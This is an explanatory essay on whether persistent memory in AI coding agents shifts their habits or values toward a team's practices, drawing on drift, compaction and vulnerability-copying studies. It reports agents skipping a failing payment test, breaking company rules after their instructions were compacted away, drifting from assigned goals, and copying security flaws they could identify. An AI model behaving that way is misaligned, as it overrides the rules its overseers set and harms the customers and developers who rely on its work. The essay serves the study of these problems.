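# Does persistent memory make AI agents' values drift toward the norms of their workplace?

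## Agents, memory and workplace norms

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and takes many steps to finish a task. A coding agent, for example, searches a project's files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the results and tries again. Many agents now also have persistent memory, meaning they can store information in one session and read it in a later one while the model itself stays the same. Companies add memory so that an agent doesn't have to relearn every project from scratch. But memory can also carry one team's habits into the agent's later work, perhaps for other people. People disagree about how much this happens in practice and whether it amounts to a change in the agent's values.

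Suppose a coding agent joins a team that runs an online shop. The automated test that checks whether a customer can pay is flaky, meaning it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, and the developers are used to skipping it before a release. While preparing a release, the agent sees the test fail, finds that the last several releases went out without it, and skips it too. Nothing breaks, and the agent saves a note for later sessions: "Skip the flaky payment test before release." A month later, the agent reads the note while preparing a release for a different project, with different developers, where a payment test has just failed.

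The example is invented, though existing products have all the features it requires. On the second project, the failure might be noise or a real fault that will charge customers twice, and the note doesn't help determine which.

### Why an agent starts each session blank

A language model generates text from its context window, the limited amount of input it can read at one time. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a program, often called a harness. In the cycle that *Memorix* (Zhang, Song et al., 2026) describes, the model writes a request to use a tool. The harness intercepts the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the end of the context window, and the model reads the result before writing more.

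That cycle does not change the model. The model keeps nothing after it answers, so anything that looks like memory comes from the software around it, as Rijo explains in *Agent memory* (2026). According to Anthropic's documentation, its widely used coding agent, Claude Code, starts every session with an empty context window and then loads any files saved for it by users and earlier sessions.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an agent resets after each task, its designer can reason about safety one session at a time. If the current instructions are clean and the current tool calls are permitted, earlier sessions cannot make the agent unsafe. The paper calls an agent "always-on" if its behaviour depends on state built up earlier, whether or not it runs continuously. One of its examples is a coding assistant that remembers the conventions of a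 repository (a project's code and its history) for weeks. Checking only the current session is not enough for such an agent. When it moves to a second team, it could skip a payment test because of what it remembers from earlier work, even if all the new team's instructions are clean.

### Where experience can stay

During the first release, the agent's context window holds the whole episode, including the failing test and the records of earlier releases. All of that disappears when the session ends unless something saves it elsewhere.

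Saved notes are the simplest way for an agent to carry a workplace norm from one session to the next. Claude Code writes itself notes for each repository and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of their index file at the start of every session. According to Anthropic, the notes cover build commands, debugging insights, style preferences and "workflow habits". Skipping a test on release day is a workflow habit, so it could be saved too.

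Other systems keep records of past episodes and search them for cases that resemble the current task. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) arranges these systems by how much they process the record. Some store the raw sequence of observations and actions. Others store a reflection, which is a critique or lesson drawn from one episode. Those that process the record most compare many episodes and extract general rules. In the shop, the raw record would show which test failed and what had been done in the earlier releases. A reflection might read "the payment test was blocking the release and skipping it worked", and a general rule might be "skip flaky tests before release". Luo and colleagues see the abstraction as progress, since raw records are bulky and full of errors. In this case, though, each step drops circumstances that the agent would need on the second project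 to see that the lesson may not apply.

A skills file is a set of notes that an agent writes for its later sessions on how to do a kind of task. Zhang and colleagues explain that the harness normally shows the model only the names and short descriptions of its skills. The agent opens the full text when it judges a skill relevant, so it would open a skill on preparing releases whenever it prepares a release. Ding and colleagues warn that, with this sort of reuse, an agent can apply a procedure drawn from one success where it no longer fits.

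Instruction files work differently, because they are written mostly by people and the harness loads them automatically. The common ones are AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which contain instructions for working in a repository. An agent may not follow them. Anthropic describes both CLAUDE.md and the agent's own notes as context, and recommends using a hook for anything that must happen every time. A hook is a command that runs at a fixed point regardless of what the model chooses.

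Whether agents follow a rule can depend heavily on how it is delivered. Zhang and colleagues gave agents the same rules in eight different ways and ran each of nine small tasks four times per delivery method. When they renamed CLAUDE.md to AGENTS.md, which Claude Code did not load in their test, compliance on three of the tasks fell from four runs in four to none. Agents never followed a rule about which instructions take priority, however it was delivered. Four runs is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large. In any experiment on agents and norms, an agent that appears to ignore a norm may never have received it.

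A codebase can pass earlier decisions on to agents that have no memory feature. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the term "repository precedent" for past implementation decisions that may guide later changes, and observe that code shows what earlier developers chose but seldom why. If the shop's release script leaves out the payment test, every agent that opens the script sees the omission, even one with no notes or history. Once an agent edits the script, later agents read its choice too.

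The last place is the weights, the numbers that training sets inside the model. Continual fine-tuning, the repeated updating of a model's weights on data from its own use or from tasks it made for itself, changes them directly, while storing memory in any of the other places leaves them unchanged. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, a 2026 survey, distinguishes memory held as context, in weights, in hidden numerical states and in workspace files, and notes that these forms differ in how easily people can inspect and correct them. A developer who dislikes the note about the payment test can open the file and delete the line, but the weights contain no such line to delete.

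### The memory loop

These stores matter for norms because agents both write to them and act on them. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, write the update as

m(t) = F(m(t−1), a(t−1), o(t)).

Here m(t) is the agent's memory at step t. F stands for whatever procedure updates the previous memory, m(t−1), by adding, revising or deleting an entry, based on the action the agent has just taken, a(t−1), and its current observation, o(t). The agent's choice of action in turn depends, according to Luo and colleagues, on its standing instructions, its current observation and whatever it retrieves from memory.

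In the shop the loop runs like this:

1. The agent acts: it leaves out the payment test.
2. It gets feedback: the release goes through and nobody complains.
3. It writes: F adds the note.
4. It retrieves: in a later session the harness or the agent brings the note back into the context window.
5. It acts again, now with the note in view.

Step 2 provides little feedback. If skipping the test let a fault through, the fault may not appear until weeks later, after F has recorded the episode as a success. The loop also limits the evidence the agent gets, since an agent that skips the test never sees it catch anything.

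*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, found that Cline and Gemini CLI give the model a tool for writing its own lasting instructions. Codex CLI instead uses a background process, in which one model extracts memories from recent sessions and another consolidates them.

GitHub (2026) describes how its Copilot agents store, check and update memories. When an agent finds something likely to matter later, it stores a short fact, a reason, and citations to the supporting lines of code. When a new session starts, the system adds the repository's most recent memories to the prompt, with an instruction to check the cited lines before relying on them. If the code contradicts a memory, the system encourages the agent to store a corrected version. If the memory holds up and proves useful, the agent stores it again, which renews its date. GitHub's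 example is effectively a team norm, though GitHub does not call it one. The code review agent detects how a team names and formats its log files, the coding agent later applies the same format to a new service, and the command-line agent uses it to find the right log.

GitHub tested the checking step by planting false memories that cited irrelevant or missing code, and reported that agents consistently caught and corrected them. This is good evidence that the step catches false notes, but much weaker evidence that it catches accurate notes about bad practices. The note on the payment test could cite the release script, and because the script would leave the test out, the memory would pass and get a fresh date. Checking the note against the code would confirm that the shop skips the test, but not whether skipping it is a good practice.

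In GitHub's randomized comparison on real users, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes with memory and 83% without it. The gain is real, but a merge means only that the team accepted the work. The merge rate would rise whether the agent had learned to write better code or had only learned the team's preferences.

Su and colleagues list "value drift" among the risks of memory, meaning that repeated exposure to biased or misaligned content gradually shifts what the agent values. Their formula describes a changing memory, but it doesn't establish whether a changed memory ever amounts to changed values rather than changed habits.

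### How common memory is, and how far a note travels

Persistent memory was common in deployed agents by the end of 2026. In March, GitHub announced that Copilot's memory was on by default for individual subscribers (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026), and Claude Code also writes notes for itself by default. Five of the 13 agents in *Inside the Scaffold* had no persistent memory, and four of those five existed mainly to run benchmarks. Most of the agents built for interactive work had some, though Aider's was only a configuration file that the user writes. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer memory in chat, and Amazon sells it as a cloud service, according to Rijo. In December, Dotson reported on a shared memory for Salesforce's business agents (*Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory*, 2026).

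Instruction files have also spread. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories in October and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in 26.3% of them, and in 59.6% of the 89 with the most stars. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) also found higher adoption in more popular projects, and found both files in 231 of its 1,000 repositories. These figures count features and files, not how often an agent at work reads an old note and acts on it.

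They also leave open whether a note from one project reaches another, which the flaky-test example depends on. Often it will not. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot uses facts about a repository only in that repository and deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days. Claude Code also keeps its own notes separate for each repository. But both products can carry other information between repositories. Copilot stores a user's personal preferences and applies them in every repository where that user works, and a Claude Code user can keep an instruction file that covers all projects on the machine. Whether a note spreads therefore depends largely on how the system records the episode. "This repository's payment test is flaky" would stay in that repository, while "This developer skips flaky tests before a release" would apply wherever the developer works, and Copilot would keep it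 beyond 28 days if it had used it in that time.

### Norms, precedents and rules

A workplace norm is a way of acting that members of a team or project follow and expect of one another. Social psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what people in a group visibly do, from injunctive norms, which are what they approve of or punish. In the shop, the descriptive norm is to skip the payment test. The injunctive norm could favor either skipping it or running it. The developers might be irritated with a colleague who held up a release over a test everyone knows to be unreliable. Or they might all skip it while thinking they shouldn't, and the lead engineer would be appalled to see the habit written down as advice.

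An agent is poorly equipped to distinguish what people do from what they approve of. Release records show what people did, but approval and disapproval appear mainly in review comments, in conversations, and in what people let pass without remark. Much of that never reaches a file the agent can open.

A precedent is an earlier choice, visible in code or records, that can serve as a model for the next one. It need not reflect any norm. A single release without the payment test might have happened only because a developer was tired. A written rule explicitly states what to do, but a team may follow it, ignore it or have forgotten that it exists. The shop's AGENTS.md could require every test to pass before release while the release script leaves one out.

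Zarzycki notes that people learn a project's norms through review of their work. Agents often start without that history, which is partly why projects write such rules. Nearly all the instruction sets in the census contain at least one rule, and the median set runs to 818 words. About half of the repositories with instructions have a rule on verifying work before declaring it done. Only 4.9% of the files with rules on writing tests forbid weakening a test to make it pass. These shares are rough, because language models did most of the labelling and a human reviewer agreed with their choice of topic only about half the time. It may matter more for the payment test that 74.0% of directives come with no reason. The reason in "Skip the payment test, because the bank's test server is down on Fridays" would let an agent see that the advice doesn't carry over to a project with another bank.

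Rules and an agent's own notes are also becoming harder to tell apart. Zarzycki found that 36.4% of the instruction sets had a later edit with an AI tool's mark in its record, although the mark does not show which words the agent wrote.

Storage blurs the categories further. Ding and colleagues observe that in agents built on language models, a skill, a fact and a record of an episode are often all stored as text, with only a tag to distinguish them. "Skip the flaky payment test before release" began as an observation of what one team did, but the stored note is worded like a rule, and an agent that reads it a month later has little evidence that nobody ever made it one.

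## How to tell changed values from changed habits

Suppose that, on the second project, the agent reads its note and skips a payment test that was working properly. Its behavior has changed since it joined the shop, but its values may not have. It may wrongly believe that this test is flaky too, or it may be repeating a routine. Or it may now care more about releasing on time than about catching faults. That would be the most worrying explanation, because it would affect much more than payment tests.

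### Herd's argument that memory changes alignment

Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want it to pursue. Herd (2025) argued in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that language models with memory will accumulate new beliefs and behaviours, which may change their "effective alignment". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system as capable as people at most tasks.) The argument has four premises, and there is an objection to each.

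1. Developers will give agents memory, because agents that learn on the job are worth more. Herd compares an agent without memory to a person with severe amnesia, who could do simple office work from written instructions but would never learn to spot the common errors. The objection in 2025 was that agents were too incompetent to direct their own memory, which Herd conceded. Products now write notes for themselves by default, so this premise has held up.
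2. A memory that can store useful lessons can also store lessons that affect alignment. Herd's harmless example is a belief about which folder reports belong in. The same memory could hold the belief that "LLM agents are a type of person", or a skill for hiding actions. But this only establishes what memory could hold. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a reply from an AI safety research organization, takes the worry seriously but calls the risk speculative, for lack of clear concrete examples.
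3. An agent that acts on such lessons is, in effect, differently aligned. Against this, a new belief can change conduct and leave values alone. Someone who learns that a fire alarm is broken stops leaving the building when it rings, but cares about fires as much as before.
4. Developers will find it hard to prevent this learning. Redwood Research answers that they can almost always reset the AI to its initial state, since it did not start out badly misaligned. They can also delete memories periodically, or have a copy without the memories monitor the agent. But a reset discards the useful lessons too, and somebody has to notice that the agent needs one.

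Most of the disagreement about values concerns the third premise. Herd thinks the original training still matters when an agent has memory. When a commenter predicted that most current alignment work would fail, Herd replied that a learning agent is still built around a language model, so that model still needs to be aligned, but that current methods probably leave a gap. Herd also thought researchers could test the effects of learning without waiting for more competent agents.

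### What each explanation predicts

In this section, a value is a consistent tendency to favor some outcomes over others across tasks and settings. A habit is a response to a familiar cue, made without weighing the outcomes again. A convention is a practice the agent follows because the people around it do, and drops where they act differently. A belief is something the agent treats as true. These definitions concern what an agent does, so they apply whether or not it has inner experience.

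All four could explain why the agent skipped the test in the shop, but they predict different behavior on a second project where the payment test is reliable and the team always runs it.

| What the agent picked up | Why it skipped the test in the shop | What it would do on the second project |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | It took the failure for noise | Stop skipping once it sees evidence that this test is reliable |
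| Convention | The developers there skipped it | Run the test, as this team does |
| Habit | A failing payment test before a release triggered the routine | Skip the payment test but treat other checks normally |
| Value | It put a prompt release above the risk of a fault | Skip the payment test and also cut other slow checks, such as a backup before a database change |

Seeing the agent skip the payment test doesn't show whether its habits or its values changed, because either change would lead it to skip the test. How the agent handles the backup is more informative, because its note doesn't mention the backup.

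### Removal, transfer and conflict

The removal test checks whether a change survives without the memory. For the flaky-test agent, the tester deletes the note and has the agent prepare the same release again. The tester also has to hide the shop's release script and records, or the agent could pick up the practice again from those. As long as the weights stay the same, removing everything the agent has stored or can read from its earlier work must restore the original agent, so if the change survives, the tester missed something. The change could be in the model itself only after continual fine-tuning.

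The pattern of recall can sometimes show where a change is stored. In a comment under Herd's post, the writer gwern noted users' reports that ChatGPT recalled things from other sessions either completely or not at all. This suggested that the system retrieved saved text, because retraining would have produced fuzzier recall. *DriftGuard* (2026) estimates, while an agent is running, how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in its behavior. It is designed to catch memories planted by attackers, but the same kind of measurement could be useful for an honest note about a payment test.

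But a change that disappears when the memory is removed could still have been a change in values. People deploy the model and its memory together, and the combination might consistently put speed above safety even if the model alone would not. Removing the memory mainly shows where the change is stored and how to undo it. The other two tests give better evidence of whether values or habits changed.

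The transfer test looks for the change in a new setting, such as the decision about the backup. It needs a control, because any added text can alter what a model writes. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) compared stored details about a user with noise text as a control. The user details shifted models' reasoning on open-ended questions by roughly 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations, depending on the model, and this effect was statistically distinct from that of the noise. This is good evidence that memory affects reasoning on questions with no checkable answer, but weaker evidence about agents, because the models only gave written guidance in a single turn. For the flaky-test agent, a suitable control would be a note of the same length about something irrelevant, like the shop's logo.

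In the conflict test, the new project explicitly requires every test to pass before release. An agent that had only learned a convention should comply. If an agent skips the test anyway, that could indicate a value, or that the agent never loaded the rule or failed to apply it.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) dealt with part of this problem in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* by testing conflicts in both directions. Their agents worked through 12 coding requests under a rule in AGENTS.md, while comments in the code argued against it. In one version, the rule required the agent to pass on raw user records and the comments argued for privacy. In the other, the rule required anonymized records and the comments argued for more useful data. The researchers ran each version ten times per model.

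When the comments favored privacy, GPT-5 mini went from never breaking the rule to breaking it almost every time. When they opposed privacy, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 almost never broke it. Grok Code Fast 1 showed the opposite pattern and drifted away from privacy. A single violation might only mean that an agent is bad at following rules, but a consistent difference between the two directions suggests that it gives one outcome more weight than the other.

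The evidence isn't conclusive. The strongest comments read like orders from a legal department, so an agent might have broken the old rule because it seemed to have been given a newer one. The agents also had no memory of earlier sessions. The preferences found in the experiment probably came from the models' training, and the results don't establish that a workplace can instil new ones.

None of these tests settles whether a change is good or bad, which needs separate criteria.

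### Two copies in two firms

Testing for acquired values is easier with two copies of one model. Suppose firm A skips flaky tests before a release, while firm B never releases with a failing test. One copy works at each firm for six months and keeps its own notes. Both copies started with the same weights, so any consistent difference must come from what happened at the firms.

For the removal step, the experimenter swaps the two copies' notes. If the copy from A then runs every test and the copy from B starts skipping them, the difference was in the notes.

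To test transfer, each copy takes its own notes to a third firm, where it must decide whether to make a backup before changing a database. Neither set of notes mentions backups. If A's copy skips the backup more often, it has learned something more general than a routine for flaky tests.

To create a conflict, the third firm adds a rule requiring backups and a deadline that makes the rule inconvenient. If A's copy also breaks this rule more often than B's, that is fairly strong evidence that its values have changed, at least while it has its notes. If both copies comply equally well, A's copy has probably learned a default that it gives up when told to.

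The experimenter would need several copies of the agent in each firm, because the same agent can act differently from one run to the next. The difference between the firms would have to be clearly larger than the differences among copies in the same firm.

### Is the agent only playing a role?

A sceptic could accept a positive result on all three tests and still deny that the agent values anything. On this view, a language model continues whatever text it receives. If its history is full of skipped software tests, the agent acts like a colleague who skips them until the text changes.

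*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) found that every agent tested drifted from its assigned goal under pressure, and drifted more after spending longer on a temporary goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the earlier paper's stock-trading simulation with newer models. The agents were instructed to maximize profit while other messages pressed them to reduce emissions. They held to the profit goal for 30 steps, with only minor fluctuations.

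The researchers then had Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted. With GPT-4o-mini's history in their context windows, both generally drifted further in the same direction. They had made none of the earlier trades, so it's hard to see how they could have acquired new values by making them. It seems more likely that they were continuing a pattern.

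How strongly a model's history affects its behavior evidently depends on the model as well as the context. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the profit goal after the same takeover. In a separate test, Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions to favor low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal.

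Whether an agent's values have changed or it is only playing a role matters for predicting and correcting its behaviour. A common reply to the sceptic is that conduct matters either way, and this is right about the harm. Customers who are charged twice because an agent let a fault through won't care which explanation is true. But removing the text that suggested a role should end the role, whereas it should not undo a change of values. An agent might even recognize as a flaw something it has just copied, which fits playing a role better than a change of values.

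With persistent memory, however, the text may never go away. If the harness loads the same notes every morning, the agent takes up the same role each time. Until somebody edits the notes, its conduct could be very hard to distinguish from that of an agent with new values.

### Forgotten rules and random changes

An agent can also start skipping tests without having learned anything from its workplace. Long sessions fill the context window, so harnesses use compaction, which replaces older text with a short summary that may leave out the rule to run them.

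*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this with seven models and nine tasks. In one example, a company forbids email to outside addresses. The agent refuses to send a contract to an outside lawyer and continues with other work. The harness then compacts the session, and when the user asks again, the agent sends the contract.

No agent broke a rule while the full text was in context, but one round of compaction raised violations to 30%. In a closer analysis of five models, the violation rate was zero when the rule survived in the summary and 38% when it didn't. Chen also wrote a summary that left out the rule and gave it to one model, GLM-5.1, which then broke the rule 60% of the time. Adding the rule back reduced violations to zero. This is strong evidence that the violations came from forgetting, since a lasting change in the model's values would not disappear so easily.

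Forgetting mostly affected rules that the models had no other reason to follow. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as spending limits, but by only 6 points for safety norms that models often respect anyway, such as not deleting a live database. When Chen repeated the compaction, violations climbed from 0% to 78% over four rounds. On a graph, this rise would look like an agent gradually adopting bad values, even though the agent was only losing its instructions.

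Rewriting can also distort a memory. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li et al., 2026) gives an invented example in which repeated summaries turn a user's liking for mildly spicy food into a love of very spicy food. The memory "Skip the flaky payment test" could similarly lose the word "flaky", although nobody in the shop ever skipped a reliable test.

Drift toward a norm differs from forgetting and random change because local practice sets its direction. Copies of a model at two firms with different practices should move apart, each toward its own firm's practice. If the copies are only forgetting rules, both groups should move toward the same trained defaults. If the changes are random, copies within one firm should differ from each other as much as from copies at the other firm.

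### Does drift level off?

A simple model can illustrate why an agent might move toward a norm without fully adopting it. The numbers here are invented. Let v(t) be the agent's tendency to skip a doubtful test after t releases, from 0 for never to 1 for always. The firm's norm is n, and v0 is the tendency that the model had from training. Then

v(t+1) = v(t) + a(n − v(t)) + b(v0 − v(t)).

At each release, the agent closes a fraction a of the gap between its current tendency and the norm. Its training pulls it back by a fraction b of the gap between its current tendency and v0. The agent stops changing when the two pulls cancel, which happens at

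v = (a·n + b·v0)/(a + b).

If a firm always skips doubtful tests, n = 1, and if a model initially never skips them, v0 = 0. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the agent's tendency to skip them rises from 0 to 0.1, then 0.16, then 0.196, and settles at 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so it ends up skipping a quarter of the doubtful tests.

The resting point depends heavily on the strength of the two pulls. Reducing b to 0.1 or raising a to 0.3 would double it to 0.5. The increase in a could happen if every skipped test left another note or precedent. If b were 0, the agent would adopt the norm completely but would not go past it.

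If the norm and the training agree, the agent ends up at their shared position whatever the sizes of a and b. Another result from Saebo and colleagues loosely fits this. GPT-5 mini had a rule to favor speed over an extra login check, while the code contained comments in favor of the check. By the ninth request, it was breaking the rule in every run.

In the model, v would return to v0 gradually if the firm's influence ended. This is an important departure from reality, because a real agent with unchanged weights could go back as soon as somebody deleted its notes.

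Some measurements suggest that drift levels off. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far the outputs of several open-weight models diverged from those of GPT-4.1 over a conversation. They fitted a straight line relating each change in divergence to the current level of divergence. A downward slope means large divergences tend to shrink, and the resting level is where the predicted change is zero. The equation above has the same form, with a slope of −(a + b). For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the estimated resting level was 20.4, and reminders of the goal lowered it to 17.6.

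This supports the model only modestly. One of the two sets of experiments ran for just eight turns, and with so few turns this method tends to find a downward slope even when the changes are random. Dongre and colleagues also studied losing track of a conversation, which they distinguish from departing from intended values.

The evidence for unlimited drift is weaker still. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, cites simulations by Lam and colleagues as suggesting that behaviour diverges significantly after about 1,000 interactions, and warns that this is an order-of-magnitude estimate. But their paper presents a conceptual framework and reports neither a simulation nor that figure. It includes a theorem in which drift grows in proportion to the number of updates, but the theorem assumes that the errors from each update add up, and errors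 in different directions would partly cancel. The paper lists roughly linear drift as a hypothesis for future experiments. Chu also describes the process as diffusion, which would make it random drift rather than movement toward a workplace norm.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) estimates that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions and that decline speeds up later. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, and Rath describes them as projections. The paper's stability index also falls when an agent changes the order in which it uses its tools, so an agent that found a better way to work could count as drifting. Rath leaves open whether drifting systems eventually settle.

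## What coding agents copy from existing code

A workplace can change an agent's habits or values only if the agent picks up what people there do. This is fairly easy to test with coding agents, because a researcher can rewrite the code around a task without changing the task and see whether the agent's work changes. Such experiments in late 2026 found that agents copy a great deal, including security flaws that they can identify when asked. But they copy more narrowly than the phrase "absorbing local norms" suggests, and in other studies they read useful code and ignored it.

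### Choices with two right answers

Zhu and colleagues ran 5,625 trials on choices where either option works. Their main test repository was a small web service for managing tasks and projects. It had six endpoints, each handling one kind of request. Three were for tasks (create, update and list) and three for projects. The agent had to add a seventh endpoint to fetch a single task.

The assignment left one of six details open: whether to return a task's ID as a number or as text, whether to name a field "project_id" or "projectId", whether to call a yes-or-no field "completed" or "is_completed", whether to wrap the response in an outer layer, how to report an error, or whether to find a label with a lookup table or a chain of if-statements. Hidden tests accepted both options, so the agent had no reason based on correctness to prefer one.

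In the first stage, the researchers deleted all six endpoints to see what agents chose without an example. For each choice, two Claude models and two GPT models took the same option, generally the most direct one, in 359 of 360 runs. In the second stage, the researchers put the endpoints back. When all six used the opposite option to the one the agents had chosen, the agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs (the matching numbers are a coincidence).

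So a strong default had almost no effect when all the existing code went against it. Mixed codebases were more informative. To make them, the researchers rewrote one, two or three files, either among the task endpoints or among the project endpoints, and left the rest unchanged.

| Files rewritten to the alternative | Adoption when they were task files | Adoption when they were project files |
|---|---|---|
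| 1 of 3 | 21% | 0% |
| 2 of 3 | 49% | 0% |
| 3 of 3 | 96% | 4% |

The agents were adding a task endpoint, and they followed the task files. They had not simply overlooked the project files. In all 45 runs where Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an ID format and some project files disagreed with the task files, it had the project files in its context window, and it discussed the conflict in 22 of those runs. The task files were both more closely related to the job and in a different place, so the experiment cannot show whether relevance or location explains the choice.

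Copying also depended on which files contained the example. One GPT model never returned IDs as text when the create and update endpoints did so, but always did when the update and list endpoints did. Sonnet 4.6 adopted "projectId" in 11 of 15 runs when the only example was in the list endpoint, but never when there were two examples in the other task files. The list endpoint may have had more influence because listing tasks is the operation most similar to fetching one, though Zhu and colleagues did not establish why.

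In the flaky payment test example, if agents rarely carry a pattern from the project files to the task files of one small repository, an agent is unlikely to carry a habit from the shop to a different company through the code alone. It would need something else, such as a saved note.

### What the instruction to follow conventions changes

In the second stage, the prompt asked agents to follow the conventions of the existing code but did not name the choice under study. Zhu and colleagues wanted to mirror the guidelines that many projects give contributors. As a result, the 359 of 360 runs partly measure obedience, because an agent that finds six endpoints returning IDs as text and does the same is following the prompt.

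The result shows that agents can work out an unwritten convention and will set aside their own default to follow it. It does not show that they would do this without being asked to follow conventions. Comparing it with the first stage doesn't settle the question, because that stage had no endpoints, so agents had no conventions to follow whether or not they were asked.

The instruction explains much less about *which* code the agents followed. "Existing code" includes both the project files and the task files, but when the two conflicted, the agents nearly always followed the task files.

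The same preference appeared in four open-source repositories written in Python, Go and TypeScript. In all 945 classifiable runs that passed the tests, agents handled errors the way the nearest code did. They were less consistent about wrapping responses, doing so in 148 of 210 runs when the local code did and never when it didn't. In the Go repository, one GPT model always copied the wrapper and Sonnet 4.6 never did. Zhu and colleagues say these tasks gave no guidance about the choice, but that description would also fit the second-stage prompt.

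In the third stage, a conflict test, all six endpoints used one option, and the researchers tried to get the agent to use the other. The agent used the other option in none of 60 runs without guidance, 59 of 60 with a written rule, 38 of 60 with a code example, and all 60 with both. With the code example alone, the GPT model used the other option in all 30 of its runs, but Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 8 of 30.

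The rule stated that it took precedence over the existing endpoints, and the code example did not. No condition tested a rule without that statement, so the statement may explain most of the rule's advantage over the example, rather than the fact that the rule was written in prose. The rule was just as effective in an instruction file as in the task description. In the open-source repositories, a rule in the instruction file raised success from 0 of 120 runs to 117 of 120.

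These agents were much more obedient than those in the small test by Zhang and colleagues, where agents never followed a rule about which instructions take priority. Here the rule only had to take priority over existing code. By the definitions above, an agent that gives up a practice as soon as someone writes down a different one has picked up a convention. Nothing in these results suggests that it came to prefer the practice for its own sake. The results also give a reason to build tools that collect a repository's unwritten norms and turn them into explicit rules.

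### Copied vulnerabilities

Copying the format of an ID does no harm. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested whether agents also copy security flaws. Their main comparisons gave agents no instruction about existing code, so the results also help show whether agents copy unprompted.

In each of the first experiment's 96 tasks, an agent built a small web application in a folder alongside up to five finished applications. It did not need these neighbors for its task. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each neighbor, and also ran every task with no neighbors. They then attacked the new application with ready-made exploits, such as requests designed to read files outside a permitted folder. A run counted as a success only if the application worked and withstood every attack.

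Insecure neighbors lowered the success rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points across three agents, and secure neighbors raised it by 4.4 points. These effects are small, but they occurred even though the neighbors were irrelevant to the task and the prompt did not mention them. Copying therefore protected some applications and damaged others.

The second experiment used 20 pairs of tasks in five real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. In each task, the researchers removed a stretch of code where a memory-safety error had once let the program read or write outside the memory meant for it, and the agent had to fill the gap. The two tasks in a pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check. The researchers then ran the completed program on an input known to trigger the original error.

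All five agents did much worse when the similar code was insecure, by 35.4 percentage points on average and between 25 and 49 for each agent. GPT-5.6 Sol's code passed in 91% of runs when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it was insecure. In one task from OpenSC, which is software for smart cards, it had to build a file path, and another file did much the same for a different card. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the bounds of the path when that file did and left the check out when it didn't.

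Sun and colleagues suggest that the effect was much larger here than in the web applications because agents rely more on existing code when they need it for the task, as they did in the C and C++ projects. The selection of tasks probably contributed too. Of 1,507 candidate bugs, 804 had a fix within a single function, and only 253 of those had sufficiently similar code elsewhere in the project. The researchers reviewed about 50 of these by hand and kept 20. The 35.4-point gap therefore applies to bugs with a close template in the project, which most bugs lack. The study also had no neutral version of the surrounding code, so the gap combines the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones.

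The researchers then tried other prompts, including one that asked agents to explore how the repository organized its code and to follow the same structure and style. It did not mention security, but the gap in the C and C++ tasks widened for every agent, to between 39 and 55 points. An instruction to follow conventions strengthens copying but isn't necessary for it. Zhu and colleagues gave their agents such an instruction, so those agents would probably have copied less without it, though still a good deal.

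Another version told agents to be careful when using existing code and not to bring in bugs from it. Both this warning and a general reminder to follow good security practice narrowed the gap, but 11 to 32 points remained across the five agents. With the general reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol passed every run in secure surroundings but failed 32% of runs in insecure ones.

In the web applications, agents warned to be careful copied fewer flaws from insecure neighboring code than agents told to follow the existing style, but they also learned less from secure neighboring code. They seem to have relied less on existing code of any quality, although the warning was meant to help them tell good code from bad. The warning restored Claude Opus 5 to the level it reached with no neighboring code, but GPT-5.6 Sol did no better with the warning than with no instruction.

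Another comparison bears directly on values. The researchers surrounded the new application with neighboring code whose flaws could not occur in it. If agents had learned from that code that nobody there cares about security, they should have made other kinds of mistakes. The effects were small and inconsistent, even when the prompt told agents to follow the existing style, and the flaws that agents did introduce mostly belonged to the same class as those around them. The researchers therefore found copied patterns but no broader carelessness. The comparison covers only exposure within a single session, so it doesn't show what months in the same surroundings might do.

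### Recognizing the flaw afterwards

After an agent had written vulnerable C or C++ code, Sun and colleagues asked it to review its work for bugs. The three agents they questioned identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. In a separate continuation of the same session, the researchers asked the agent why it had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, it said it had followed other code, which contained a similar flaw.

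The first of these numbers means that in most cases the agents could recognize the flaw and still wrote it. A false belief that the code was safe is therefore at best a partial explanation. If it were the full explanation, more capable models would probably solve the problem. A change in values doesn't fit well either, since the agents readily described the flaw as a bug. The behavior looks more like convention or habit, with the agent matching the code around it without stopping to evaluate it.

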